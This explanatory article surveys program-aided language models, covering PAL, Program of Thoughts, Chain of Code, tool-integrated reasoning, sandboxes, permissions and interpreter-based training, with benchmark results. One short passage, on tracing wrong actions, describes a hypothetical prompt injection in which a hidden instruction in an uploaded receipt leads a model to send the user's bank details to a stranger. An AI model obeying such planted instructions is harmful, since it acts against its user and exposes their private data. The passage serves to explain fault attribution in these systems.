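# Program-aided language models: how they reason by running code, and how the combined systems are tested, contained and governed

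## How a language model and an interpreter share a problem

A program-aided language model answers a question by writing a computer program, which ordinary software then runs to get the result. A language model is a neural network that produces text, including code, by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software that runs the program, called the executor, is usually an interpreter for Python, a common programming language, but it can also be a logic solver or a proof checker. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *PAL*, where they had a model turn word problems into short Python programs and left the calculating to the interpreter. Solving problems this way is called program-aided reasoning, and as of late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer it in their commercial models.

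A language model can write a correct program for a sum and still fail to do the sum itself, which seems odd at first.

### Good plans, bad sums

People add long numbers from right to left because each column may carry a 1 to the next, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. In 147 + 255 = 402, an example from Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann's *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), a model that writes one digit at a time has to begin with the hundreds digit. That digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. Baeumel and her co-authors found that models look ahead only one digit, which is often enough but fails in this case.

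Large models make the same kind of mistake on longer numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked seven systems, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers and write just the answer. They set 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Six of the seven fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made errors at 20 digits. (The seventh could run code.) Two kinds of slip explain 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

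- **Close carries.** The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.
- **Misalignment.** The model shifts one number sideways, as if it were adding 5,555,550 to 123,456 when the question gave 555,555. GPT-5 receives long numbers in tokens of three digits, and it did better when the length was a multiple of three, so the way software cuts numbers into tokens probably plays a part.

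The carry errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 2% and 15 close carries, about the number in a 75-digit sum, that probability is 74%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

When language models get a multiplication problem wrong, their answers tend to be close. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% exactly right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which is good for an estimate but useless for a bank balance. Researchers still disagree about how models do arithmetic internally. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate circuits for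 separate digit positions and interpreted them as a structured procedure, whereas Nikankin and colleagues had argued that models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of small pattern rules with no algorithm behind them.

Planning a calculation is a different task from carrying it out. The plan for a shopping problem (multiply price by quantity, subtract from what you started with) is the same whether the numbers have one digit or seven, and training text is full of such problems. Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing a 2022 model's written reasoning on ordinary questions with its reasoning on the same questions with large numbers substituted. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the reasoning was nearly identical, and the model had failed only at the arithmetic.

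A Python interpreter has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It always adds two 75-digit whole numbers exactly because it follows a fixed procedure. But it cannot interpret a question in English, and it will run a program that adds where it should subtract without reporting an error. Researchers describe this contrast by calling the model neural and the interpreter symbolic. A neural system computes with millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training, and it can handle loose, varied input but sometimes makes mistakes. A symbolic system manipulates explicit symbols according to written rules, and is as reliable as the rules and the input allow.

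### Olivia's bagels

Olivia has $23. She buys five bagels at $3 each. How much money does she have left?

A model working in text alone might write: "Olivia starts with 23 dollars. Five bagels at 3 dollars each cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. 23 − 15 = 8. She has 8 dollars left." Reasoning steps written in ordinary language before the answer are called a chain of thought. Here the model does both the reasoning and the arithmetic, and it produces every number, including the 15 and the 8, by predicting tokens. If it had predicted 16 for the cost, it would most likely have subtracted 16 from 23 and answered 7.

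With an interpreter available, the model writes something like this instead (adapted from the program in *PAL*):

```python
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
answer = money - spent
print(answer)
```

The question then travels through the system as follows.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts the question into a prompt with some instructions and sends the text to the model. Gao and colleagues also put a few worked examples into the prompt, and the bagel question was one of them.
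2. The model writes the program. All of the interpretation happens here: $23 is the starting amount, "each" calls for multiplication, "left" calls for subtraction. Neither 15 nor 8 appears anywhere in what the model has written, and so far nothing has run.
3. The harness picks the code out of the model's output and hands it to the interpreter, which runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment.
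4. The interpreter multiplies, subtracts and prints 8. It has received six lines of Python and nothing about Olivia.
5. The harness collects the 8. Gao and colleagues stopped at this point: they ran each program once and took the result as the answer. Current products send the result back to the model, which writes a sentence for the user or, if the problem needs it, another program. Program-aided reasoning in several rounds, where the model reads each result before it continues, is tool-integrated reasoning.

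For a calculation like this one, the model and the interpreter exchange plain text. Google's *Code execution* documentation for its Gemini models gives the example of a request to add up the first 50 prime numbers. The response contains the model's text, the code it wrote and the result of running that code (5117), each labelled separately so that a developer can tell them apart. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation says that a command returns its printed output, any error messages and a return code, which is 0 when the command succeeds.

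A return code of 0 means only that the program finished without fault. A program that computed 23 + 15 would also return 0, even if the problem called for a different calculation. A program that runs without fault but does not represent the problem that was asked contains a translation error, which the interpreter cannot detect.

Handovers between the model and the interpreter can fail too. In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, the seventh system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, usually added the numbers with a short Python script. It did far better than the other six but still made mistakes. In some cases the model had not used the tool, and in others it miscopied the interpreter's correct sum.

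### Five parts and what each controls

The **model** generates the text, so it determines whether there is a program, what the program contains, and what the user is told about the result.

A language model can only write a request for something to run, and the **harness** carries out that request. The harness also passes the model its input, gives it tools and keeps its memory. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, express this as an equation in which a language model that can act equals a language model plus a harness. The terms are not yet standard. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" to mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the software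 that makes the agent run.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these become outdated as models improve. Anthropic's engineers had built resets into a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold. A later model may not need the resets, so the harness can need changing when the model is replaced.

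The **executor** determines what the program does, and so what result or error it produces. A code interpreter is an executor, usually for Python, that a developer gives a model as a tool to call while it works.

The **sandbox** limits the running code's access to files, the network, credentials (passwords and access keys) and computing resources. The bagel program needs almost none of these, but the same interpreter will run any other Python, including a program that deletes files. Anthropic's container for running code has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection. Google stops code after 30 seconds. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a separate product for longer tasks, in which the harness and credentials stay outside the sandbox. Developers can reconstruct a run from that product's log of every model call, tool call and result.

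**Permissions** are the rules about which actions are allowed and which need approval first. They are easy to confuse with the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation for Codex, its coding agent, the sandbox sets technical boundaries, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before crossing one. In the default mode for local work, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the user's project folder, but must ask to go further. A user can also switch off both the sandbox and the prompts, and then neither protects the rest of the machine from a bad program.

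A hybrid system is the model, harness, executor and sandbox taken together, operating under whatever permissions someone has set.

### From database queries to built-in interpreters

Turning an English question into something a machine can execute is much older than language models. In the early 1970s William Woods's LUNAR system translated geologists' questions about moon rocks into database queries. People wrote the translation rules for such systems by hand, and the systems worked only within a narrow subject.

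*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the more recent line of work. Google's dialogue model LaMDA could call a calculator and a translator. MRKL, a 2022 design, used the language model to route each part of a problem to a specialised module, and TALM trained smaller models to write tool calls and use the results. OpenAI's 2021 model Codex (not the company's later coding agent of the same name) could solve problems by generating executable code, which removed the need for a separate tool for every kind of calculation.

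Early in 2022, researchers showed that a model solves more problems when its prompt contains a few examples with the reasoning written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. By the end of that year, *PAL* and a similar method, Program of Thoughts, had replaced the written arithmetic with code, and Binder had used code to coordinate a model with other tools. These methods required no retraining, only prompting a model that had already learned to write code.

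Commercial versions let the model retry failed code. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation describes a model that keeps rewriting and rerunning a failed program until it works, and Google allows up to five retries. These products also give the model more discretion over whether to run code. Anthropic lists simple arithmetic among the requests that Claude answers directly, so today Claude would probably solve the problem about Olivia's bagels without the interpreter. Developers can override this choice. One of OpenAI's examples instructs the model to write and run code for every maths question, then asks it to solve 3x + 11 = 14.

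### When the answer is wrong

Suppose the system reports that Olivia has $15 left. The model may have written 23 − 5 − 3, or it may have set up the problem correctly but printed the amount spent, which is also 15. Both are translation errors, and testing the Python interpreter would not find them. Testing the model in a text-only condition, without an executor, might also miss them, since a model can get the answer right in prose and still write a bad program. It is also possible that the program printed the correct answer, 8, and the model miscopied it, so identifying the cause requires a record of the run.

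Wrong actions are harder to trace. Suppose Olivia uploads her receipts, and one file contains a hidden instruction to send her bank details to a stranger. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads lead it to act against its user's wishes. If the details are sent, the fault could lie with the model for following the instruction, the harness for connecting a tool that could send them, the sandbox for having an open network connection, or the permissions for not requiring Olivia's approval. Different companies may have built each of these. The model's own account doesn't settle the matter either. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent tells the customer a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

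Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score for the pair can show that something is wrong without showing where, and one part can score very well while the fault is in another. Any wrong answer or harmful action therefore raises the questions of which part failed and whose test would have caught it.

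## Translating a problem into a program

An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the answer depends on how well the model translates the question into code. In *PAL*, Gao and colleagues got usable translations from a 2022 model by prompting alone.

### Examples without answers

Gao and colleagues started from chain-of-thought prompts, replaced the prose reasoning in each example with a program and left out the final answer. A prompt with *k* examples then has this form:

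(question 1, program 1), (question 2, program 2), …, (question *k*, program *k*), new question

The model continues the pattern by writing a program for the new question. No example shows a computed result, so the pattern doesn't require one. Gao and colleagues reused the example questions from earlier chain-of-thought prompts where these had been published, so that PAL could not score higher merely by having better questions.

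Python ignores lines that start with #, which are called comments. For some tasks, the examples had a sentence of ordinary reasoning in a comment above each step. Comments brought no further benefit for maths problems, so Gao and colleagues kept only descriptive variable names there, such as `money_initial` and `bagel_cost` in the program about Olivia's bagels. Python would run the same program just as well with `a` and `c`, but descriptive names help the model keep track of what each number stands for while it writes the next line.

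Gao and colleagues ran each program in a single pass for simplicity, though they noted that one could also run it piece by piece. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes this single pass as a limitation of PAL and of the very similar Program of Thoughts.

### Thirteen tasks and one harder test

Gao and colleagues tested PAL on 13 tasks with Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time. Eight were sets of school word problems, and the other five involved coloured objects in a row, a table of penguins, dates, counting, and repeating words according to instructions. PAL beat chain of thought with the same model on all 13. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems with 1,319 test questions, the score rose from 65.6% to 72.0%. The gain was much larger on counting tasks, such as finding how many items in a list are vegetables, where the score rose from 73.0% to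 96.7%. It was smaller on one-step sums, where the score rose from 91.9% to 94.6%.

PAL's lead over chain of thought on GSM8K shrinks when the model gets more attempts at each question. With 40 attempts and a majority vote, PAL reached 80.4% and chain of thought 78.0%, so the gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.4.

GSM8K hardly tests arithmetic, since about half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought solved 23.1% of these problems and PAL 61.2%. (These figures come from the main results table. The running text gives 20.1% and 61.5%, which doesn't change the picture.)

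This is the most striking result in *PAL*, but the answer key came largely from PAL itself. Working out 1,319 new answers by hand was impractical, so Gao and colleagues took the programs that had answered the original questions correctly and reran them with the larger numbers. Where PAL had failed, they sampled more programs until one gave the right original answer, and they solved the last 50 problems by hand. They inspected 25 of the programs and found no mistakes. But a wrong program can reach the right original answer by luck, and if one did, the key contains an error that PAL is more likely than chain of thought to reproduce.

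The large numbers also make some questions absurd. In one, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. Chain-of-thought prompting gave −55,828,829 as the number of yellow cars, while the correct arithmetic gives −46,593,607. Absurd questions like this may partly explain why PAL's own score fell by 11 points. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as one-digit ones, so most of that drop probably comes from worse programs or errors in the answer key.

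### Program of Thoughts

Shortly after *PAL* appeared, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) presented almost the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that prose is a poor medium for large numbers, equations and anything repetitive. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time gets 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time. A Python loop takes a few lines however many times it repeats. For equations, they gave the programs access to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One of their examples asks for an interest rate and leads to a cubic equation. The model names the unknown `interest_rate` and writes down how the other amounts depend on it, and SymPy then solves the equation.

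With Codex, Program of Thoughts scored 71.6% on GSM8K and 61.8% on GSM-Hard, practically the same as PAL. It scored about six points higher than PAL on two other sets of word problems, but Chen and colleagues had chosen their prompt examples separately for each data set. Their most useful addition was testing on FinQA, a set of finance questions about company reports, with figures often in the millions. Codex scored 40.4% on it with chain of thought and 64.5% with programs.

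Chen and colleagues also tried the method with an instruction and no examples. The model solved 57.0% of GSM8K problems this way, against 40.5% when it reasoned in prose. However, it often wrote its reasoning in comments and left out the code. They fixed this by slightly lowering the probability of the # character, which starts a comment in Python.

Some questions need a little reasoning in language after the calculation. If two trains set off at 11 AM and a program finds that they meet after 2.05 hours, answering the question still requires converting that to a clock time and matching it to a multiple-choice option. For such questions, Chen and colleagues gave the program's result back to the model, which completed the answer in prose.

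### Taking the method apart

PAL's gain could come from the interpreter, the step-by-step layout of the code or the words in it. Gao and colleagues tested these possibilities on GSM8K with ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time.

| What Codex did | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Gave an answer with no reasoning | 19.7% |
| Wrote a program, then stated the result itself | 23.2% |
| Wrote the program as a single line, which Python ran | 47.8% |
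| Wrote a program with single-letter names, which Python ran | 59.0% |
| Reasoned in prose (chain of thought) | 65.6% |
| Wrote a full PAL program, which Python ran | 72.0% |

The 23.2% result is the best evidence that the interpreter matters. The model wrote the same kind of program but had to work out the output itself instead of running the code in Python, and it did far worse than when it reasoned in prose. A likely reason is that prose records each intermediate result (5 × 3 = 15, then 23 − 15 = 8), while a program leaves every calculation until it runs, so a model that has to state the program's result must do all the calculations at once.

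Accurate arithmetic explains only part of PAL's advantage, because Python also ran the one-line programs, and they scored 24 points below full PAL. Gao and colleagues describe this as a fall to the level of answering directly, but that overstates the drop, since the one-line programs scored 47.8% and direct answers only 19.7%. Chen and colleagues got a similar 45.8% when their model had to write a single equation. Breaking a problem into lines evidently helps the model work out what to calculate.

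Variable names matter for the same reason. Replacing them with single letters lowered PAL's score by about 13 points, and adding comments that explained each letter brought it back up to 69.0%. In Chen and colleagues' version of the experiment, single letters lowered the score from 71.6% to 60.2%.

This may also be why adding a calculator to chain of thought had helped so little, raising Codex's GSM8K score by only 2.3 points in earlier work. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the rigid software that had to find the calculations in the prose and correct them.

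PAL doesn't help a model that can't write code. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K in prose and 8.6% with PAL. Its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 46.9% in prose and 65.8% with PAL. For text-davinci-003 the figures were 65.3% and 69.8%, so PAL's lead shrank from 19 points to less than 5 as the models got better at reasoning in text.

### Right if the program is right

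According to Gao and colleagues, PAL's final answer is guaranteed to be accurate if the program correctly represents the question. (Python rounds most decimal fractions very slightly, which rarely matters for problems at this level.) The guarantee doesn't cover translating the question into a program, and it doesn't indicate how often the model does that correctly. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that running code makes the computed result exact but moves part of the difficulty elsewhere.

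Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of them, the program had the right formula but the wrong numbers, usually because the model had picked the wrong value from the source. In 33%, the numbers were right but the formula was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, reports an example simple enough to follow line by line. Mike had five pen pals and has dropped two. The others each send him two letters a week, five pages long, and he replies in kind. If a page takes him six minutes, how many hours a week does he spend writing? A correct program might look like this:

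```python
pen_pals = 5 - 2
letters = pen_pals * 2
pages = letters * 5
hours = pages * 6 / 60
print(hours)
```

It prints 3.0, which is right. Kutakh gave the question to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which solved it every time in prose and every time with PAL. When the model instead wrote its code in steps and read each result before continuing, it answered 6 in all eight attempts at the original question. It had apparently counted the letters Mike receives as well as those he writes. A program with that mistake differs in one line:

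```python
letters = pen_pals * 2 * 2
```

This version prints 6.0. Python checks that a program follows the language's grammar, that every name has a value and that each operation suits the values it gets, and both programs pass. The second would be correct if the question were how long Mike spends reading and writing when he also reads at six minutes a page. Python runs the same lines and returns the same result whichever of the two questions someone asked, so neither the output nor an error message can show that the program answers the wrong question.

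Running the program again prints the same 6.0. A person might catch the error if the result were absurd, like the negative number of yellow cars, but six hours of writing a week is believable. A checker has to compare the program with the question to find this mistake. A second attempt by the same model may not help, because it can misread the question in the same way, as it did here eight times in a row.

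The error may lie in the question or its answer key. In another of Kutakh's problems, Pat is filling a flower bed 111 feet long with plants 12 inches wide. She leaves 1.5 feet between them, already has 17 and pays $6 for each new one. The model gave about $162 with every method, while the answer key has $342. Kutakh attributes this to a failure of understanding, though he allows that the problem could be ambiguous. A foot of plant plus 1.5 feet of gap makes 2.5 feet, which gives room for 44 plants, so Pat buys 27 for $162. The answer key's $342 comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, ignoring the width of the plants, so the translation error seems to be in the key.

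### Lines that no interpreter can run

Python has no built-in way to tell which objects are vegetables, so in PAL's counting task the model sorted them while writing the program. It listed the potatoes, onions and other vegetables with their quantities, left out the chair and the fridges, and had Python add up the list. This works for a handful of objects but less well for counting the sarcastic remarks in a long essay, and nobody knows how to write an ordinary function that detects sarcasm.

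Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, let the model write the program as though such a function existed. It can call `is_sarcastic(sentence)` without ever defining it. The system then goes through the program line by line:

1. Python tries to run the line. If it succeeds, the harness records the new values of the variables.
2. If Python reports an error, the harness sends the model the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables' values. The model writes down what the values should be after that line.
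3. Python carries on from those values.

In one example, someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and asks how many fruits they have. The model supplies the return value of `is_fruit` for each object, and Python runs the loop and adds up the fruits, giving 7.

Li and colleagues tested Chain of Code on 23 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, using text-davinci-003. It scored 84%, compared with 72% for chain of thought. Using Python alone scored 48%, because programs for the language tasks almost always failed to run. Having the model simulate every line, without Python, scored between 57% and 63%. Chain of Code's advantage over chain of thought came from the algorithmic tasks, and the two methods were about equal on the language tasks. The advantage was smaller when the examples in the prompt came from other tasks instead of the same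 task, with Chain of Code scoring 61% and chain of thought 55%.

The guarantee becomes weaker, because the answer is now right only if the program is right and the model has simulated its lines correctly. If each call to `is_fruit` is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the calls for six kinds of object are all right with probability 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Some calls also have no settled answer. A botanist, for example, would count the pepper as a fruit and get 8.

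Chain of Code can also hide mistakes that PAL would reveal with an error message. It sends any line that raises an error to the model, even if the cause is a misspelt variable name. The model can then fill in a plausible value, and the run continues without reporting the error.

Other systems similarly mix exact and inexact steps. Hu and colleagues describe ViperGPT, in which the model writes Python that calls image-recognition software. If the software labels a pear as an apple, the program will report the wrong number of apples even though Python counts correctly.

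### How much of the gap is left

PAL's lead over reasoning in prose has disappeared on school problems with small numbers. Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. The model scored 97.9% in prose and 97.2% with PAL on the original questions, and 96.6% and 95.5% on the altered ones. Changing a question turned a right answer into a wrong one 18 times in prose and 31 times with PAL, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). This is one small study of one inexpensive model, many of the problems are variants of the same questions, and the model may have seen them in training. Even so, a lead as large as PAL's earlier six points would have been easy to detect.

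In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 1,800 questions they wrote about fees, interest and payments under real credit card agreements. When answers within 5% of the correct figure counted as right, every model scored higher with programs than in prose, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The gains were largest for models that were weak in prose. With a stricter tolerance of 0.2%, however, GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with programs (68.9% against 70.0%).

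| Model and questions | Text | Program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GSM8K (Gao and colleagues) | 65.6% | 72.0% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K (Chen and colleagues) | 92.0% | 97.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, original school problems (Kutakh) | 97.9% | 97.2% | −0.7 |
| Codex, FinQA (Chen and colleagues) | 40.4% | 64.5% | +24.1 |
| GPT-4, FinQA (Chen and colleagues) | 58.2% | 74.0% | +15.8 |
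| Llama 3.3, credit cards (Hiray and colleagues) | 69.6% | 75.8% | +6.2 |
| GPT-5, credit cards (Hiray and colleagues) | 76.7% | 79.0% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, credit cards (Hiray and colleagues) | 77.6% | 79.1% | +1.5 |

FinQA and the credit card questions are different tests, so the table can't show exactly how fast the gap in finance has closed. But for the strongest models that Hiray and colleagues tested, the gap is now a couple of points.

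Once code handles the arithmetic, the model's remaining work is mostly translating the problem into a program. One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, unless the balance is below $15, in which case the customer pays the whole balance. A program that computes `max(0.02 * balance, 15)` looks right and runs without errors, but it gives a minimum payment of $15 for a customer who owes $10. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They found a wrong formula or rule in 35 and a missed condition in 27, with both in some answers. Only 7 contained a calculation error, so perfect arithmetic would have corrected at most 7 of the 50.

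Reasoning in text has caught up with reasoning in code largely because developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, which takes many tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports that a Gemini model used 21.3 times as many tokens at its highest thinking setting as at its lowest, and did worse on some tasks. Code may achieve similar results with fewer tokens. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compared four ordinary models that could use code with the matching reasoning models. Three of the four did better on average over eight tasks, and they used tokens more efficiently.

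Reasoning models still lose precision in long financial calculations. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) raised the score of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, from 83.2% to 87.8% by having a second model write the program. They also corrected or clarified between 10% and 30% of the questions in four older finance sets. DeepSeek-R1's score on one of these sets rose from 71.0% to 83.5% after the revision, even with stricter marking. That change is much larger than a gap of one or two points between text and code.

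None of these comparisons retests the seven-digit numbers of GSM-Hard, where PAL had its biggest lead. Bie and colleagues found that most of the 2025 models they tested on addition already made mistakes at 20 digits, which suggests that an interpreter still helps with very large numbers. But they had the models write only the answer, and a model that can first work through the columns in text may need the interpreter less.

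## Running code repeatedly and training models to use the results

PAL runs each program only once, so the model cannot repair a program that crashed or use one result to decide what to calculate next. Tool-integrated reasoning makes both possible by running the model and the interpreter in a loop. By late 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) described this approach as a baseline feature of advanced models that act through tools.

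### A problem in three turns

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the loop applied to a competition problem. The task is to find the smallest prime *p* whose square divides *n*⁴ + 1 for some whole number *n*, and then the smallest *m* for which *p*² divides *m*⁴ + 1.

1. The model writes some reasoning and a program that searches for *p* and *m*, then stops.
2. The harness runs the program, which returns (17, 110), and adds this to the context, the text that the model reads before it continues.
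3. The model writes a second program to check that 17², or 289, divides 110⁴ + 1. The interpreter returns "True", which also joins the context.
4. The model writes no more code and answers 110.

The check in step 3 confirms only that 289 divides 146,410,001. If the first program had skipped a smaller *m*, the second would still have returned "True".

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write the loop like this:

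(*y*₀, *c*₀) ~ π(· | *x*)

*o*₀ ~ CI(*c*₀)

(*y*₁, *c*₁) ~ π(· | *x*, *y*₀, *c*₀, *o*₀)

Here *x* is the problem, π is the model, and CI is the code interpreter. In each turn the model writes text *y* and code *c*, and the interpreter runs the code to produce an output *o*. The vertical bar means "given", so in the second turn the model writes its text and code given the problem and everything from the first turn. The sign ~ means the model samples its text and code from a probability distribution, so a second run may differ. The loop continues until a turn contains the final answer.

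Harnesses differ in what they send back to the model. Shang and colleagues' harness returns the program's output, an error message, or a notice that the program ran out of time. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) pass on only the last line of an error message, because the rest is mostly file paths. They also cap the number of programs the model can run per answer. After that, the harness ignores any further code and the model has to finish in text.

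When a wrong program runs without error, the model gets no error message to prompt it to check its work. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, examined 960 answers that their model gave to 60 competition problems. Of the 615 wrong answers, 36.0% contained only programs that ran without error. Of the 345 right answers, 39.4% contained at least one program that failed.

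Bai and colleagues suggest that failed code may help by making the model revise its work, but their results only weakly support this. Every program ran without error in 60.6% of the right answers, and the last program did in 65.5%, so only about 5% of right answers involved a failure followed by a working final program. In about a third, the last program failed and the model still got the answer right.

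### Learning from recorded sessions

Reasoning models can use an interpreter without special training, but they tend to use it inefficiently. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRT*, found that DeepSeek-R1 often started a long calculation in text before turning to code, and then redid in text what Python had already computed. For 30 competition problems, they inserted sentences into the model's reasoning at these points, including a reminder that it need not doubt Python's arithmetic.

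Training on these sessions, and on others generated and filtered afterwards, raised the scores of a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) by about 4 points across five maths tests. The trained model also used about 30% fewer tokens on the hardest problems.

Learning to imitate recorded sessions is usually the first of two training stages. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) produced its sessions automatically from written solutions, replacing the manual calculations with code and its output and discarding any session that ended in a wrong answer.

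In this stage, training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the session more probable given the tokens before it. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues define the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

*L* = −(1 / Σ δⱼ) × Σ δⱼ log *P*(*X*ⱼ | earlier tokens)

where *X*ⱼ is the *j*th token and *P* is the probability that the model assigned to it. The switch δⱼ is 1 for tokens that the model has to write and 0 for tokens that came from the interpreter. In the prime-number example, the model's sentences and programs count towards the loss and (17, 110) does not. The model still reads (17, 110), because everything it writes afterwards depends on it. But counting those tokens would train the model to guess what programs print, and it has an interpreter for that.

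Developers leave out the interpreter's tokens in the second stage too. Li, Tang and colleagues found that this made training much less likely to collapse.

Researchers have not settled how much imitation a model needs. Li, Zou and Liu skipped the imitation stage. Shang and colleagues used it only to teach their model to follow instructions and format its calls. The model then scored 3.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students that has 30 problems a year. Almost all of its later performance came from the second stage.

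### Rewarding the right answer

Imitation teaches only the kinds of tool use found in the recorded sessions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model works on problems with a live interpreter, and training makes the successful sessions more likely. In Payoungkhamdee and colleagues' version, a session receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't.

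To decide how strongly to reinforce a session, they compare it with other attempts at the same problem. This is group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.5 and have a standard deviation of about 0.87. The right answer's advantage is 1.5 ÷ 0.87, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The other cases work the same way:

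| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in sessions with a positive advantage, lowers it in the others, and limits the size of each update. All the tokens the model wrote in a session share one advantage, so a pointless program in a successful session becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

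If every attempt at a problem succeeds, there are no failures to compare with the successes. When this happened for over 70% of the problems in a batch, Shang and colleagues switched to a harder set.

Feng and colleagues trained ReTool with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing. The newer method, group-relative advantage, uses the group's average instead. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues repeated ReTool's training with the newer method in 2026 on three smaller models, and all three improved a great deal. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, rose from 43.8% to 67.5% on the 2024 AIME, although imitation alone had lowered its score to 40.8%.

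They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the recorded sessions to add more checking and backtracking. This helped the two weaker models but hurt Qwen3-8B, whose average score on three tests after reinforcement learning fell from 74.0% to 65.6%.

### Three systems from 2025

| System | Parameters | Training steps | 2024 AIME with code | 2024 AIME, text-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | 7 billion | – | 43.3% | about 29% |
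| ReTool | 32 billion | 400 | 67.0% | 40.0% (1,080 steps) |
| rStar2-Agent | 14 billion | 510 | 80.6% | 50.4% (2,000 steps) |

ReTool offers the fairest comparison of the three. Feng and colleagues trained the same starting model with and without code, and first gave the text-only version its own written solutions to imitate. On the 2025 exam the gap was smaller, 49.3% with code against 36.7% without.

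ToRL's score of 43.3% is uncertain because it comes from a single attempt at each of 30 problems, 13 of which the model got right. The same model averaged 37.9% when Bai and colleagues gave it 16 attempts per problem.

The text-only figure beside rStar2-Agent comes from another group, which trained the same base model with a different method. A better comparison is with Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained from that base model to reason at length in text. It scored 79.3% on the 2024 exam and 70.4% on the 2025 exam, against 80.6% and 69.8% for rStar2-Agent. Their accuracy was nearly equal, but on the 2024 exam rStar2-Agent used 9,340 tokens per answer and Qwen3-14B used 14,748. This matches the comparisons of single programs with prose, where long reasoning in text has caught up on accuracy but is still less efficient.

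Commercial models have since moved past these scores. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as nearly perfect on the 2025 exam.

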